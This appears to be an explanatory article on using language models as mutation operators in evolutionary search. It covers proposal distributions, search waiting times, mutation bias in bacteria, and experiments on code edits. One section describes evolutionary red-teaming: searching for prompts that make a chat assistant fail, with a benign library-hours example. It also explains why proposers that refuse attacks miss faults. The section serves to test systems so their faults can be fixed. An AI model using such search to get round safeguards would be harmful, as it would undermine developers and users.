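# How using language models as mutation operators changes what evolutionary search can discover

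## Evolutionary search and the step that language models took over

Evolutionary search is a family of computer methods for finding good solutions by trial and error. A search starts from one or more candidate solutions, makes altered copies, scores each copy, keeps some, and repeats, often many thousands of times. This cycle is modeled on natural selection. Engineers have used it to design digital circuits, tune how robots move, repair bugs and write programs. Its main attraction is that people don't have to know beforehand what a good solution looks like, as long as they can score the candidates.

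For decades, evolutionary search altered candidate solutions mostly at random. Since 2022, researchers have increasingly used a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, to make these alterations. The rest of the procedure has hardly changed. But a search can keep only the solutions it has tested, and it tests only what the altering step produces, so using a language model for that step changes which solutions the search can realistically reach.

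### The loop, on one small program

Picture a robot on a grid of squares, in a room with walls around it. Some squares hold a resource worth collecting. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, use a language for controlling such a robot that has only seventeen words, and a complete program in it can be one line long:

```
IF(IS_WALL(FORWARD), TURN_LEFT, MOVE_FORWARD)
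```

Suppose a robot's program is the single line "if there is a wall ahead, turn left; otherwise take a step", and the computer runs it once per clock tick. The robot walks to the nearest wall and then circles the room along its edge forever, collecting whatever lies on its path but nothing from the middle.

To find a better robot, a search starts with this program as the *parent*. A *mutation operator*, which is any procedure that makes a changed version of an existing candidate, produces a *child*. The computer runs the child in the room for, say, 200 ticks and counts the resources it collects. That count is the child's *fitness*, the score used to judge a candidate. *Selection* is the rule that decides which candidates the search keeps and which of them become parents. A very simple rule keeps the child if it scored at least as well as the parent and otherwise discards it. Bigger searches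 keep a whole population and produce more children from the members with higher fitness.

*From Hand-Crafted to LLM-Based Variation Operators in Metaheuristics* (Chacón Sartori, Rodríguez-Corominas and Blum, 2026), a tutorial for people who build evolutionary searches, presents the loop in seven lines of pseudocode. A language model replaces the operation in only one line, the one that produces the child.

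Before language models, the standard way to fill that line for programs came from genetic programming, the branch of evolutionary search that evolves code, and the subject of a textbook by Poli, Langdon and McPhee (2008), *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming*. Genetic programming treats a program as a tree. The robot's program has five nodes:

```
IF
├── IS_WALL
│   └── FORWARD
├── TURN_LEFT
└── MOVE_FORWARD
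```

Classical *subtree mutation* picks one node at random, cuts it off together with everything below it, and grows a random replacement in its place. Say the pick lands on `MOVE_FORWARD` and the random generator comes up with a loop:

```
IF(IS_WALL(FORWARD), TURN_LEFT, WHILE(IS_HAZARD(LEFT), NO_OP))
```

This program is grammatical, but the robot running it never goes anywhere. A different random draw might have changed `TURN_LEFT` to `TURN_RIGHT`, and the robot would have circled the room in the other direction for roughly the same score. The only constraint on the operator is the language's grammar, so it can replace a condition only with another condition, and an action only with another action or statement.

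A language model does the same job by writing text. In the set-up of Gurkan and colleagues, the prompt explains that the task is to mutate a program for a grid-world agent, lists the permitted words, gives the parent, and adds an instruction such as "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." The model's answer is the child. If the answer breaks the rules of the language, the software sends it back with the reason for the failure, up to five times, and then tries a second model. An invented but plausible answer for the robot would be:

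```
IF(OR(IS_WALL(FORWARD), IS_RESOURCE(LEFT)), TURN_LEFT, MOVE_FORWARD)
```

Now the robot also turns left when it passes a resource on its left. It circles the room with the wall on its right, so turning left takes it into the middle, where the parent never went.

Subtree mutation can produce this child too. It has to pick the `IS_WALL` node (one chance in five), then draw `OR` from the seven words that can head a condition, `IS_WALL` from the same seven, `FORWARD` from three directions, `IS_RESOURCE` from seven and `LEFT` from three. If every word that fits is equally likely, the odds are 1 in 5 × 7 × 7 × 3 × 7 × 3, or about one in 15,000. A programmer looking for an improvement might write it on the first try, and a model trained on programmers' code has a decent chance of doing the same.

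A language model in this role is called the *proposer*. *Evolving Code with A Large Language Model* (Hemberg, Moskal and O'Reilly, 2024) sets out the general design under the name LLM_GP. The operators keep their names and places in the loop, but are now carried out by prompting a trained language model. Chacón Sartori and colleagues point out that the model's weights stay the same between calls, so its only information about the progress of a search is what the prompt includes. If the prompt contains only the parent, the model has no record of earlier attempts, even after thousands of mutations.

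### Why random edits were worth replacing

The seventeen-word language suits random mutation because its grammar guarantees that every child at least runs. Random changes break Java and Python programs more easily. A randomly moved line of Java may refer to a variable that does not exist yet, in which case the program will not compile. Swapping two random phrases in a paragraph of prose also mostly produces nonsense. A search that makes random changes like these uses most of its tests on broken programs or meaningless text.

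Brownlee, Callan and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Genetic Improvement Mutations Using Large Language Models*, measured how many mutations to a program are useless. They generated 1,000 edits of each of several kinds at random places in the most heavily used methods of JCodec, a real Java project. "Statement" edits copy, delete, replace or swap existing statements. "Insert" edits add a `break`, `continue` or `return`. For the model's edits, they sent a block of code to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, asked for five different implementations, and used the first. The counts below exclude edits syntactically equivalent to the original code.

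| Source of the edit | Edits | Compiled | Passed all tests | Distinct edits that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random statement edits | 967 | 227 | 91 | 80 |
| Random insertions | 860 | 295 | 166 | 161 |
| Language model, medium-length prompt | 645 | 331 | 292 | 154 |

About 45% of the model's edits passed the tests, compared with 9% of the random statement edits, which is strong evidence for using a model to make the edits. The last column is less favorable to the model. It repeated itself so often that only 154 of its 292 passing edits were distinct, slightly fewer than the crude insertions produced. The count also excludes about 355 of the model's 1,000 answers because they amounted to the code it had started from.

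When Brownlee and colleagues used the operators to search for faster code, the model's edits improved the running time 164 times, compared with 71 for random statement edits. However, the largest single speed-up came from random statement edits, at 508 milliseconds, compared with 395 for the model's best. The 508 deserves little weight by itself, because the best result from ten short runs on one project is noisy and GPT-3.5 Turbo is now a very old model. The more important finding is that the model produced more working edits but fewer distinct ones.

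A larger follow-up by Brownlee, Callan and colleagues (2025), *Large Language Model Based Mutations in Genetic Improvement*, covered three models and five software projects. The OpenAI model's edits passed the tests 77% of the time. Simpler prompts did better than ones with more context and examples. In 2023, by contrast, the software could not parse any of the 1,000 answers produced by the simplest prompt. Models also failed in ways that random operators cannot, such as refusing to answer.

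Random edits are less destructive than programmers tend to assume. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) applied random copies, deletions and swaps to 22 programs totalling more than 150,000 lines of code. On average, 36.8% of the mutations did not change the outcome of the programs' tests, and even the most fragile program tolerated 21.2%. The researchers also planted bugs in 11 programs and generated 5,000 variants of each that still passed its tests, leaving out the tests that would expose the bug. For eight of the programs, at least one variant fixed the bug by chance.

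Random mutation of code can work, but it is wasteful, and most of the programs that survive it behave like their parents. It rarely makes a large, coordinated change that leaves the program working. The first language-model operators became known for making such changes.

### *Evolution through Large Models*, 2022

The idea took hold with *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Gordon and colleagues, 2022). When programmers save a change to a shared project, they attach a short message describing it, so public code collections contain vast numbers of examples that include the old code, the description and the change. The researchers trained a model of 300 million parameters on such examples. To mutate a program, they gave the model the program and a message describing the change they wanted, and the model wrote the edit. Its mutations therefore approximate the changes a human programmer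 would be likely to make.

Researchers compared a language model with classical mutation on a small repair task. They planted up to five bugs in a correct 4-parity program, which takes four bits and reports whether the number of ones is odd or even. They then counted how often a single mutation fixed every bug. With all five bugs present, classical mutation never succeeded in 100,000 trials, while the model sometimes did.

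Multiplying probabilities explains most of that gap. If a random edit has a one in a hundred chance of fixing any particular bug, and the fixes are independent, the chance of fixing five at once is one in ten billion. The five fixes are hardly independent for a model that has learned what a parity function looks like, since they all follow from recognising what the program is for.

But parity is close to the easiest possible test for such a model, because it is a stock exercise with correct versions all over the internet, and the experiment rewards exactly the edit that restores the familiar version. It shows that a model can reach a program that random mutation cannot, provided that program is well known. It doesn't test whether a model can find the best program when nobody would think of writing it.

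In the main, more open-ended experiment, the model mutated Python programs that construct two-dimensional walking robots for a simulator called Sodarace, with the distance walked as fitness. Each run tested 1,024,000 programs, and the search as a whole produced hundreds of thousands that built working walkers. Lehman and colleagues used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts candidates into the cells of a grid and keeps the best in each. Their grid divided the robots by height, width and mass into 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 cells, so a tall, light walker never competed with a short, heavy one.

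Gurkan and colleagues point out that researchers have combined language-model mutation with methods for preserving diversity from the start. The variety of robots in the 2022 experiment came from both the model and the grid, so we can infer little from it about how much variety the model would have produced by itself.

A year later, *Language Model Crossover* (Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues, 2023) dropped the instruction. Crossover, the other classical way of making a child, combines two or more parents. This version lists several parents in a prompt, has the model continue the list, and treats the continuation as the children. It needed no special training and worked to some degree on bit strings, formulas, English sentences, prompts for image generators and Sodarace programs. On Sodarace, roughly 30% of the children from a six-billion-parameter model were valid robots, and putting more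 parents in the prompt generally filled more cells of the grid.

Both papers used language models that are tiny by current standards, but they introduced the loop that Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve later ran with much stronger models.

### Searching for failures

The loop works on anything that a computer can vary and score, including messages to an AI system. *Red-teaming* means searching for inputs that make a system misbehave, so that its makers can fix the faults. The model being tested is the *target*. In an evolutionary version, the candidates are prompts, mutation rewrites a prompt, and fitness measures how badly the target responds. Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 method, uses a language model as the proposer.

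Red-teaming changes what counts as success in a search. Someone repairing a system needs to know all the ways it fails, or at least the common and the serious ones, whereas a search for faster code only has to find one good answer.

Suppose a visitor asks a public library's chat assistant "Are you open on 3/4?", meaning the third of April, and gets the hours for the fourth of March. The same will happen with 5/6 and 7/8. These questions all belong to one *failure mode*, a class of inputs that make the target misbehave for the same reason. If the assistant also confuses two branches with similar names, that is a separate failure mode, which fixing the dates won't repair. A search could therefore collect ten thousand failing questions about dates and find only one problem to fix.

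Suppose the search starts from "Are you open on Saturday?" and the proposer writes variations that make the question more polite, add a child who needs a picture book, ask about a public holiday, or ask about "3 April". The assistant answers all of these sensible questions correctly. If the proposer nearly always spells out the month, the search may run for a week without testing a date with a slash in it. Selection cannot fix this, because it only chooses among questions already proposed. An operator that scrambled characters at random would produce mostly gibberish, but it would not favor dates with the month spelled out.

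The library and its proposer are hypothetical, but real proposers are also more likely to write some variants than others. A red-teaming run that finds no new failures looks the same whether the target is sound or the proposer never wrote the question that would have made it fail. If a language model writes every variant that a search tests, which variants does the search never test?

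## How the proposal distribution decides what can be found

A language model can write almost any variant. When a search misses one, it is usually because the variant is so unlikely that the search ends before it appears. To predict what a search will miss, we need to know the probability of each variant and calculate from it how long the variant would take to appear.

### Mutation as a probability distribution

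A mutation operator that receives the same parent twice will usually return two different children. The operator's *proposal distribution* gives the probability of each possible child, given the parent and the context. It is usually written q(child | parent, context). The context is everything the operator receives besides the parent. For a language model, it includes the instruction, any examples and any record of earlier attempts.

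For subtree mutation, we can calculate the probability of a particular child by hand, such as the one in 15,000 chance of producing the robot that turns toward resources. Nobody can list the probability of every child a language model might produce. But we can estimate the probability fairly well for any child that isn't too rare by calling the model many times with the same prompt and counting how often that child appears.

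Chacón Sartori and colleagues apply q to the whole variation step, including the software that checks the model's answers and sends invalid ones back for repair. If the model's unusual programs tend to break a rule and its repaired versions tend to be ordinary, the repair loop shifts probability from unusual children to ordinary ones, even though the model hasn't changed. Two prompts with the same meaning but different wording can also produce different distributions. Models often use material at the start or end of a long prompt more reliably than material in the middle, so a parent's position in the prompt can affect its children.

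Some of a proposer's tendencies don't depend on the parent. The library's proposer, for example, spells out the month whether the question is about picture books or public holidays. A tendency like this, which comes from the model's training and prompt, is the proposer's *prior*.

### Operators with no preferred direction

Theorists have an exact definition of an operator without such preferences. Per Kristian Lehre and Carsten Witt introduced it in 2010 for candidates that are strings of bits, and Doerr and Winzen (2012), in *Reducing the Arity in Unbiased Black-Box Complexity*, give it in a general form. A mutation operator is *unbiased* if its probabilities stay the same under two kinds of relabeling:

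- **Flipping values.** Choose any set of positions and flip the bits there in both parent and child. In symbols, q(x | y) = q(x ⊕ z | y ⊕ z) for every string z, where ⊕ z means "flip wherever z has a 1".
- **Rearranging positions.** Shuffle the positions of parent and child in the same way. In symbols, q(x | y) = q(π(x) | π(y)) for every permutation π.

The standard mutation for bit strings, which flips each bit independently with a small fixed probability, passes both tests. With a flip probability of 1/4, the parent 0000 produces each of the children 0001, 0010, 0100 and 1000 with probability 1/4 × (3/4)³, or about 10.5%. The parent 1010 produces the child 1011 with the same probability.

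Together the two conditions imply that q depends only on how many bits differ between parent and child. Flipping values can turn any parent into 0000, and rearranging positions then makes all children with the same number of ones equally likely. An unbiased operator can therefore favor small changes over large ones, as long as changes of the same size are equally likely.

Some classical operators depend on the order of the positions. One-point crossover, for example, cuts two parents at the same random place and joins the front of one to the back of the other, so neighboring bits usually come from the same parent.

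If each of the robot's seventeen command words were replaced everywhere with its own meaningless code, subtree mutation would return the same children with the same probabilities, in the new spelling, because it uses only the grammar. A language model's edits would change, because they draw on what words like "wall" and "resource" mean in its training text, and the codes remove that information. The formal definition covers only bit strings, although theorists have since extended it to other kinds of candidate. This renaming test applies the same idea to programs and prose. A language model fails it by design, and the knowledge that makes it fail also makes its edits work much more often than random ones.

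### How long a search waits

Suppose each proposal independently has the same chance q of exposing a particular failure mode. Many different questions can expose it, and q is the sum of their probabilities of being proposed. Let W be the average number of proposals needed to expose the failure mode. The search always makes one proposal, and with probability 1 − q it misses and is back where it started, so W = 1 + (1 − q)W, which gives W = 1/q. The chance that n proposals all miss is (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one hit is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

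Suppose the library assistant's two faults, mixing up branches and misreading dates with slashes, are equally severe because both send visitors to a locked door. One in 50 of the proposer's questions exposes the branch mix-up, and one in 50,000 exposes the date problem.

| Proposals | Chance of finding the branch mix-up | Chance of finding the date problem |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 0.1% |
| 500 | over 99.99% | 1.0% |
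| 5,000 | practically certain | 9.5% |
| 50,000 | practically certain | 63% |
| 150,000 | practically certain | 95% |

A run of 5,000 proposals exposes the branch mix-up about 100 times, but nine runs in ten never expose the date problem. In those runs, the library gets about a hundred failing questions, repairs the branch names and has no reason to suspect another fault. For a 95% chance of finding a fault, a search needs about 3/q proposals, where q is the chance that a single proposal exposes it. For the date problem, that is thirty times as many proposals as this run made.

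The proposer generates such a question only once in 50,000 tries, but the library's visitors may ask it far more often. If a third of them write dates with a slash, the assistant will regularly fail on a kind of question that the search almost never generates.

In *SPLICE*, Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026) prove a similar formula for a real system, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites another system's instructions. At each step the search holds W prompts (W no longer means a waiting time), and the model writes k new versions of each. The chance that at least one of these Wk rewrites is an improvement is at least 1 − (1 − p*)^(Wk), where p* is a lower limit on the chance that a single rewrite helps. With four prompts and eight rewrites of each, the guaranteed chance of progress per step is 81% if p* is 5%, but only 3% if p* is 0.1%.

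The theorem assumes that p* holds for every prompt that is not yet close to the best. Acharya and colleagues call this assumption proposer competence and measure a proxy for it. They acknowledge that a search driven by a language model has no end-to-end guarantee, partly because they do not control the model. The mathematics is sound, but nearly everything a user would want to know depends on p*.

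### What selection can add

The calculation for the library assumed that the odds stayed the same throughout. But selection changes the parent, and a new parent has a new proposal distribution, which can greatly shorten the wait.

Suppose a failure requires two changes, one building on the other, and each has a probability of 1 in 200. A single proposal makes both with probability 1/200 × 1/200, or 1 in 40,000, so finding the failure this way takes 40,000 proposals on average. If the search instead keeps the child with one change and uses it as the next parent, each change takes about 200 proposals, or 400 in total. Three such changes would take about 600 proposals if made one at a time and eight million if made all at once.

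The shorter wait depends on the search keeping the half-finished child as the parent. Take the path from "Are you open on Saturday?" to "Are you open on 3 April?" to "Are you open on 3/4?". The assistant answers the question about 3 April correctly, so that question scores no better than the one about Saturday. A search that keeps only improvements discards it. A search that also accepts ties keeps it, but the next harmless rewording scores just as well and replaces it, so the search moves away before a mutation introduces the slash. To get the wait down to 400, the search has to reward the question about 3 April for being halfway there. A finer fitness score might do this, or an archive that stores different kinds of question separately.

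Selection is also powerful after a chance success. Once a question with a slash has fooled the assistant, the search can generate hundreds more from it, but the proposer has to write the first one.

### Children with probability zero

A proposal distribution's *support* is the set of candidates to which it gives more than zero probability. Standard bit-flipping mutation has every possible string in its support, since any combination of bits can flip at once.

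A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws one at random according to those probabilities. With no further restriction, this process could eventually produce almost any text, but as Chacón Sartori and colleagues explain, common settings exclude the unlikely tokens. *Top-k* sampling allows only the k most likely tokens. *Top-p* sampling allows only the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. A third setting, *temperature*, flattens or sharpens the probabilities without removing any tokens.

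Suppose the library's proposer has written "Are you open on", and only five tokens could follow. The four most likely tokens add up to 95%, which exceeds the top-p setting of 0.9, so the software drops the fifth and rescales the rest. The last column shows the result of applying a temperature of 2 before top-p, which takes the square root of each probability and rescales.

| Next token | Original probability | Top-p of 0.9 | Temperature of 2, then top-p of 0.9 |
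|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday | 50% | 53% | 34% |
| Sunday | 25% | 26% | 24% |
| Christmas | 12% | 13% | 17% |
| the | 8% | 8% | 14% |
| 3 | 5% | 0% | 11% |

The digit's probability falls from 5% to zero, so it will never appear, however many proposals are sampled. Raising the temperature makes it possible again here, because the four most likely tokens then have a combined probability just under 90%. Raising the temperature would not help with top-k sampling at k = 4, because temperature never changes the order of the tokens and the digit stays fifth.

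A cut-off at one token doesn't necessarily remove a failure mode. The proposer could still write "Are you open on the 3/4?", which exposes the same fault. The failure mode becomes unreachable only if the settings block every wording that would trigger it.

Refusals have a similar effect on whole answers. If a proposer always declines to write a certain kind of attack, that kind has probability zero at any temperature. If it declines 999 times in 1,000, finding one takes a thousand times as long on average. This is awkward for red-teaming, because a model trained to be harmless is most likely to refuse the requests that testers most want to try.

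Designers sometimes deliberately limit which candidates can be proposed. Acharya and colleagues let users freeze parts of a prompt, such as safety clauses or output formats, so that no edit can change them. The search then cannot find improvements that require changing the frozen text.

A search can still find a candidate that the model has zero probability of producing from one parent, because the model may easily produce it from another. A candidate is completely out of reach only when no chain of parents that the search would keep leads to it.

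### The guarantee of eventual success

Random mutation has a theoretical advantage. In 1994 Günter Rudolph studied genetic algorithms, which are evolutionary searches over bit strings. He proved that the probability of finding the best solution approaches 100% as the search continues, provided that mutation can turn any string into any other and the search always keeps the best string found so far.

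Let δ be the smallest chance, over all possible parents, that the next child is the best solution. The chance of missing it n times in a row is then at most (1 − δ)ⁿ. If δ is above zero, this bound shrinks toward zero as n grows, and the search can't lose the solution after finding it because it always keeps the best string. If cut-offs or refusals make δ zero, the bound is 1 for every n, so the proof no longer guarantees success, although the search may still reach the solution through a series of parents.

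Losing this guarantee matters little, because it also holds for searches that are far too slow to use. If a mutation flips each bit of a 100-bit string with probability 1 in 100, the chance of going from all zeros to all ones in one mutation is 1 in 10²⁰⁰. The proof requires only that this probability be above zero. Random guessing without selection has the same guarantee, and it needs about 10³⁰ tests on average to find a particular string.

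A useful theory has to count how many candidates a search tests. Researchers therefore usually measure a search by the average number of candidates it evaluates before it first finds an optimal one, as Doerr (2018) explains in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*.

*Jump functions* show how large that number can become on a simple problem. Fitness is the number of ones in a string, except that strings close to the all-ones optimum score zero. If strings have 100 bits and those with one to four zeros score zero, an ordinary search climbs quickly to 95 ones and then has to flip the last five zeros together, which takes on the order of ten billion attempts. Doerr, Doerr and Kötzing (2018), in *Unbiased Black-Box Complexities of Jump Functions*, point out that when this zero-scoring region is very wide, all the popular randomized search algorithms need at least exponential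 time to find the optimum.

They also built an algorithm that can cross even the widest gap using only unbiased mutation. The number of tests it needs grows as a modest power of the string's length. It rates a parent by the average score of many of its children, because the parent's own score is zero and gives no information. So the selection rule, as well as the proposals, can cause a long wait.

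A search with a limited budget will almost certainly never find a child with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. It is likely to find a child only if the child's probability is around one divided by the number of proposals, or higher. A run of 5,000 proposals would probably miss the solution to the date problem, which has a probability of 1 in 50,000, even though the proposal distribution can produce it. Calling a language model takes far more time and money than flipping a few bits, so the same budget allows fewer proposals, and a child must be more probable for the search to be likely to find it.

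### When a strong prior pays off

A search without preferences has no general advantage over one with a lopsided proposal distribution, so lopsidedness is not in itself a defect. David Wolpert and William Macready showed in their *no free lunch* theorems of 1997 that any two searches that never test the same candidate twice perform equally well when averaged over all possible fitness functions.

Suppose a search tests four candidates, A to D, one at a time until it finds the single winner. If each is equally likely to win, the search needs (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.5 tests on average, whatever the order. If A instead wins in 70% of the problems people actually have, and the others win in 10% each, testing A first takes 1.6 tests on average, a random order takes 2.5, and testing A last takes 3.4.

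Real problems resemble the uneven case. The programs people want tend to look like programs people have already written, so a model trained on those programs usually tests something like A first. This is why the 2022 model could repair the broken parity program, which classical mutation never did. A prior that matches the problem well beats random variation, often by a huge factor, but a bad match is worse than no prior.

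It is harder to judge whether the prior suits red-teaming. People have already tried and written about many ways of making a chat assistant misbehave, and a language model should be good at reproducing them. But the developers have read the same material and will have fixed much of what it describes, so the remaining faults may well be triggered by prompts that the proposer rarely generates.

### Biased mutation in living things

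Biologists have studied a closely related problem. Classical population genetics often assumed that mutation was equally likely in every direction, like an unbiased operator (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026, *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*). Biologists knew that real mutation is uneven, but many thought selection would override this because its effects are so much larger than mutation rates.

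Yampolsky and Stoltzfus (2001), in *Bias in the Introduction of Variation as an Orienting Factor in Evolution*, showed that this argument assumes that the relevant variants already exist in the population. If evolution has to wait for a new mutation, the mutation that arrives first has an advantage. When mutations are rare enough, the odds of two outcomes follow a simple rule:

odds of A over B = (mutation rate to A ÷ mutation rate to B) × (A's chance of spreading ÷ B's chance of spreading)

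Arising ten times as often improves a mutation's odds of winning as much as being ten times as likely to spread through the population once it arises. Stoltzfus (2018), in *Understanding bias in the introduction of variation as an evolutionary cause*, simulated a choice between two helpful mutations, one with twice the benefit of the other. The results matched this rule in populations of 100 and 1,000. When the less helpful mutation arose ten times as often as the other, it won about five times as often. Strengthening selection for both over a 200-fold range did not change these odds.

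The same reasoning works for an evolutionary search, with q in place of the mutation rate and the chance of being kept in place of the chance of spreading. If the search keeps every improvement, the ratio of the chances of being kept is 1, and the odds depend only on q. For the library, the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favor of finding the branch mix-up first. The selection rule would have to reject 999 of every 1,000 questions that expose the branch mix-up to make the odds even.

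In an experiment on antibiotic resistance, changing the supply of mutations changed the solutions that evolution found. *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* (Cano, Gitschlag and colleagues, 2023) reviews this work, in which Alejandro Couce and others exposed 192 separate lines of the bacterium *E. coli* to rising doses of the antibiotic cefotaxime. Some lines came from a normal strain. Others came from two strains with defective DNA repair, each of which mutated more often than normal and produced its own characteristic kind of DNA change. In the gene where most of the resistance mutations occurred, each defective strain tended to become resistant through the kind of change it produced most often.

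A strong preference for certain mutations can speed up a search but lead it to worse solutions. Flanagan, Horton and Taylor (2023), in *Mutational hotspots lead to robust but suboptimal adaptive outcomes in certain environments*, studied bacteria that had lost the ability to swim. In one strain, six otherwise silent DNA changes created a hotspot, a place where one useful mutation happens unusually often. This strain regained swimming in two to six days, nearly always through that mutation. The strain without the hotspot took three to thirteen days and evolved many different solutions. When food was scarce, most of those solutions produced better swimmers than the hotspot mutation did.

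Mutation bias has less effect when helpful mutations are plentiful. Stoltzfus gives the example of a sushi conveyor with five plates of salmon for every plate of tuna, where a customer who prefers tuna may still eat more salmon because the plates pass one at a time. At a buffet with five apple pies and one cherry pie, a customer who prefers cherry takes it every time because both are on the table. In his simulations, mutation bias had essentially no influence when both variants were present at the start, even if each made up only 0.5% of the population.

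Cano and colleagues describe simulations that locate the change between the two regimes in terms of mutation supply, which is population size times mutation rate. At a supply of about 0.0001, mutation bias had its full proportional effect. The effect declined mostly between 0.01 and 1 and disappeared at high supply, because several helpful mutants were then present together and the fittest won. The effect of bias also depends on the shape of the problem. If every uphill path leads to the same peak, bias changes the route and length of the climb but not which peak the search reaches.

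In evolutionary search, a designer can put both common and rare kinds of candidate into the starting population, or generate enough proposals that the rare kind appears repeatedly. An archive can also keep both kinds so that they don't have to compete as they would in nature, but the proposer still has to write each kind once.

A bias can also become less useful over time. *E. coli* naturally favors DNA changes called transitions, which make up about 54% of its single-letter mutations, compared with 33% if all changes were equally likely. In *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations*, Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025) made strains whose mutations ranged from 97% transitions to 98% transversions, the other class of single-letter change, and measured how around 100 single mutations in each strain affected growth. Strains that exaggerated the natural bias had up to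 ten times fewer helpful mutations, while strains that reversed it had the most, probably because *E. coli* had already used up many of the good transitions during its long evolution. Reversing a bias does not always help, however, since reversing a different one, between the DNA letters G and C on one side and A and T on the other, made no difference.

Repeated red-teaming could run into the same kind of depletion. If developers fix whatever a proposer finds and then run the same proposer again, the faults that survive each round will increasingly be those triggered by inputs it rarely writes.

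## How varied a model's mutations are when nothing is selected

When a search ends with a population of near-identical programs, either the mutation operator produced little else or selection removed the rest. A *neutral chain* distinguishes these explanations by making every valid child the next parent, regardless of how it would score. No valid child has an advantage over another, so any pattern in the chain comes from the operator.

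### Three hundred mutations in a row

Gurkan and colleagues ran neutral chains of 300 mutations in their seventeen-word robot language. The researchers counted how many distinct programs each chain visited, and also how many distinct *skeletons*. A skeleton is a program with its details blanked out, so that only its structure remains. The wall-following robot has this one:

```
IF(PRED(DIR), ACTION, ACTION)
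```

The language has four sensor tests, three directions and four actions, so 4 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 192 programs share this skeleton. Changing `TURN_LEFT` to `TURN_RIGHT` gives a new program with the same skeleton. Adding a second test, as in the robot that turns toward resources, gives a new skeleton.

For the main experiment, ChatGPT wrote 50 variations on the instruction "Produce a mutated program". Some called for small changes and others for creative or exploratory ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite followed each instruction from three starting programs of different sizes, producing 150 chains. Another 150 chains used classical subtree mutation from the same three programs, with program depth limited so that programs could not become distinct just by growing.

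Each random chain visited about 270 distinct programs and 143 skeletons, while the median model chain visited about 10 skeletons. Of the model's chains, 71% visited fewer than 100 distinct programs and 87% visited fewer than 20 skeletons. In that 87%, over 93% of the mutations returned to a skeleton the chain had already visited. Most chains found nearly all their new programs in the first 50 to 100 steps.

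The wording of the instruction mattered a lot. Gurkan and colleagues ran four of the 50 instructions 30 more times each, starting from the medium-sized program.

| Operator | Distinct programs | Distinct skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| Model: "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| Model: "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
| Model: "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
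| Model: "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |
| Random subtree mutation (all three starting programs) | about 270 | about 143 |

One of the 50 instructions consistently matched the random operator over 30 runs. It would have been hard to identify beforehand, because instructions with nearly the same meaning often gave very different results.

The request for a small mutation can explain why the skeleton stays the same in the last model row, since swapping one word satisfies it, but not why the chain found only 52 programs. The medium starting program's skeleton can be filled in more than a billion ways, and swapping a single word leads to at least 40 different programs. An operator that chose evenly among those swaps would rarely return to an old program within 300 steps, while the model did so in about five of every six steps.

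Many chains ended up going back and forth between the same programs. In one, two programs alternated for most of the 300 steps. If a model's most likely change to program A produces B, and its most likely change to B produces A, the model can't detect the repetition from a prompt that contains only the parent.

The researchers also compared seven models, running one chain for each combination of model and instruction. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 programs, all with the same skeleton. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, when it reasoned before answering, produced up to 301 programs (counting the starting one) and 225 skeletons, more than the random operator. Gemini was also more varied with reasoning than without. With only one chain per combination, small differences between models could be chance, but Gemini's repeated runs agreed so closely that the gap between 1 and 225 skeletons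 is unlikely to be. All seven models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the strongest current models may behave differently.

The experiment has two larger limits. First, the robot language is artificial. Models are trained on far more Python or Java, and may have learned many more ways to change programs in those languages. Second, nobody ran the robots, so the experiment measures how much an operator varies the program text, which is only loosely related to how many useful behaviors it finds. Two programs with the same skeleton can behave completely differently, and many of the random operator's 143 skeletons may belong to robots that spin on the spot.

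In *Prompting strategies for mutation and crossover operators in LLM based evolutionary algorithms*, Simonides (2026) isolated the operator differently, taking parents from finished searches for optimization algorithms and asking for one child at a time under ten different instructions. Simonides also measured fitness, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemini 2.0 Flash's children scored on average 0.03 higher than their parents when the model was told to correct mistakes, and 0.28 lower when it was told to write an algorithm unlike the earlier ones. With a second model, the average child was worse than its parent under every instruction. Asking for something new may increase variety, but it can lower fitness considerably.

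### Edits to real programs

Brownlee and colleagues also found repetition in their experiments on Java code, though less of it. In the 2023 experiment on JCodec, 324 of the model's 645 edits were distinct, compared with 896 of 967 random statement edits.

In the 2025 follow-up, Brownlee and colleagues also tried two smaller models that run locally, Mistral and TinyDolphin. For each of the five projects, they generated 1,000 edits with every combination of model and prompt.

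| Source of the edit | Passed all tests (average) | Distinct edits (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Random statement edits | 12% | 78–94% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77% | 3–79% |
| Mistral | 31% | 56–100% |
| TinyDolphin | 7% | 74–100% |

The model whose edits passed the tests most often also produced the most repeated edits. The variety of TinyDolphin's edits is not impressive, because there are endless ways to break code. On the Commons-Net project, 836 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 1,000 edits were valid Java, 835 of those compiled and 825 passed the tests. Random statement edits were valid more often on four of the five projects, but fewer than half of the valid ones compiled and fewer than a fifth passed. The count of distinct edits compares exact text, so two edits that differ only in a variable name count as different.

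The follow-up reversed the earlier result on speed, with a model's edit rather than a random one producing the largest speed-up in all five projects. Mistral's edit was best in three projects and GPT-3.5 Turbo's in two, including JCodec. Repetition evidently didn't stop the models from finding one very good edit, which is all this kind of search needs.

The comparison favors the models in one respect, because it let each operator test the same number of edits, rather than run for the same amount of time. On Commons-Net, generating and testing 1,000 random edits took 818 seconds. In that time the search could get through 127 edits from GPT-3.5 Turbo, about an eighth as many, or 11 from Mistral. On the Karate project, random edits and GPT-3.5 Turbo's edits took almost equally long, probably because running the tests took most of the time.

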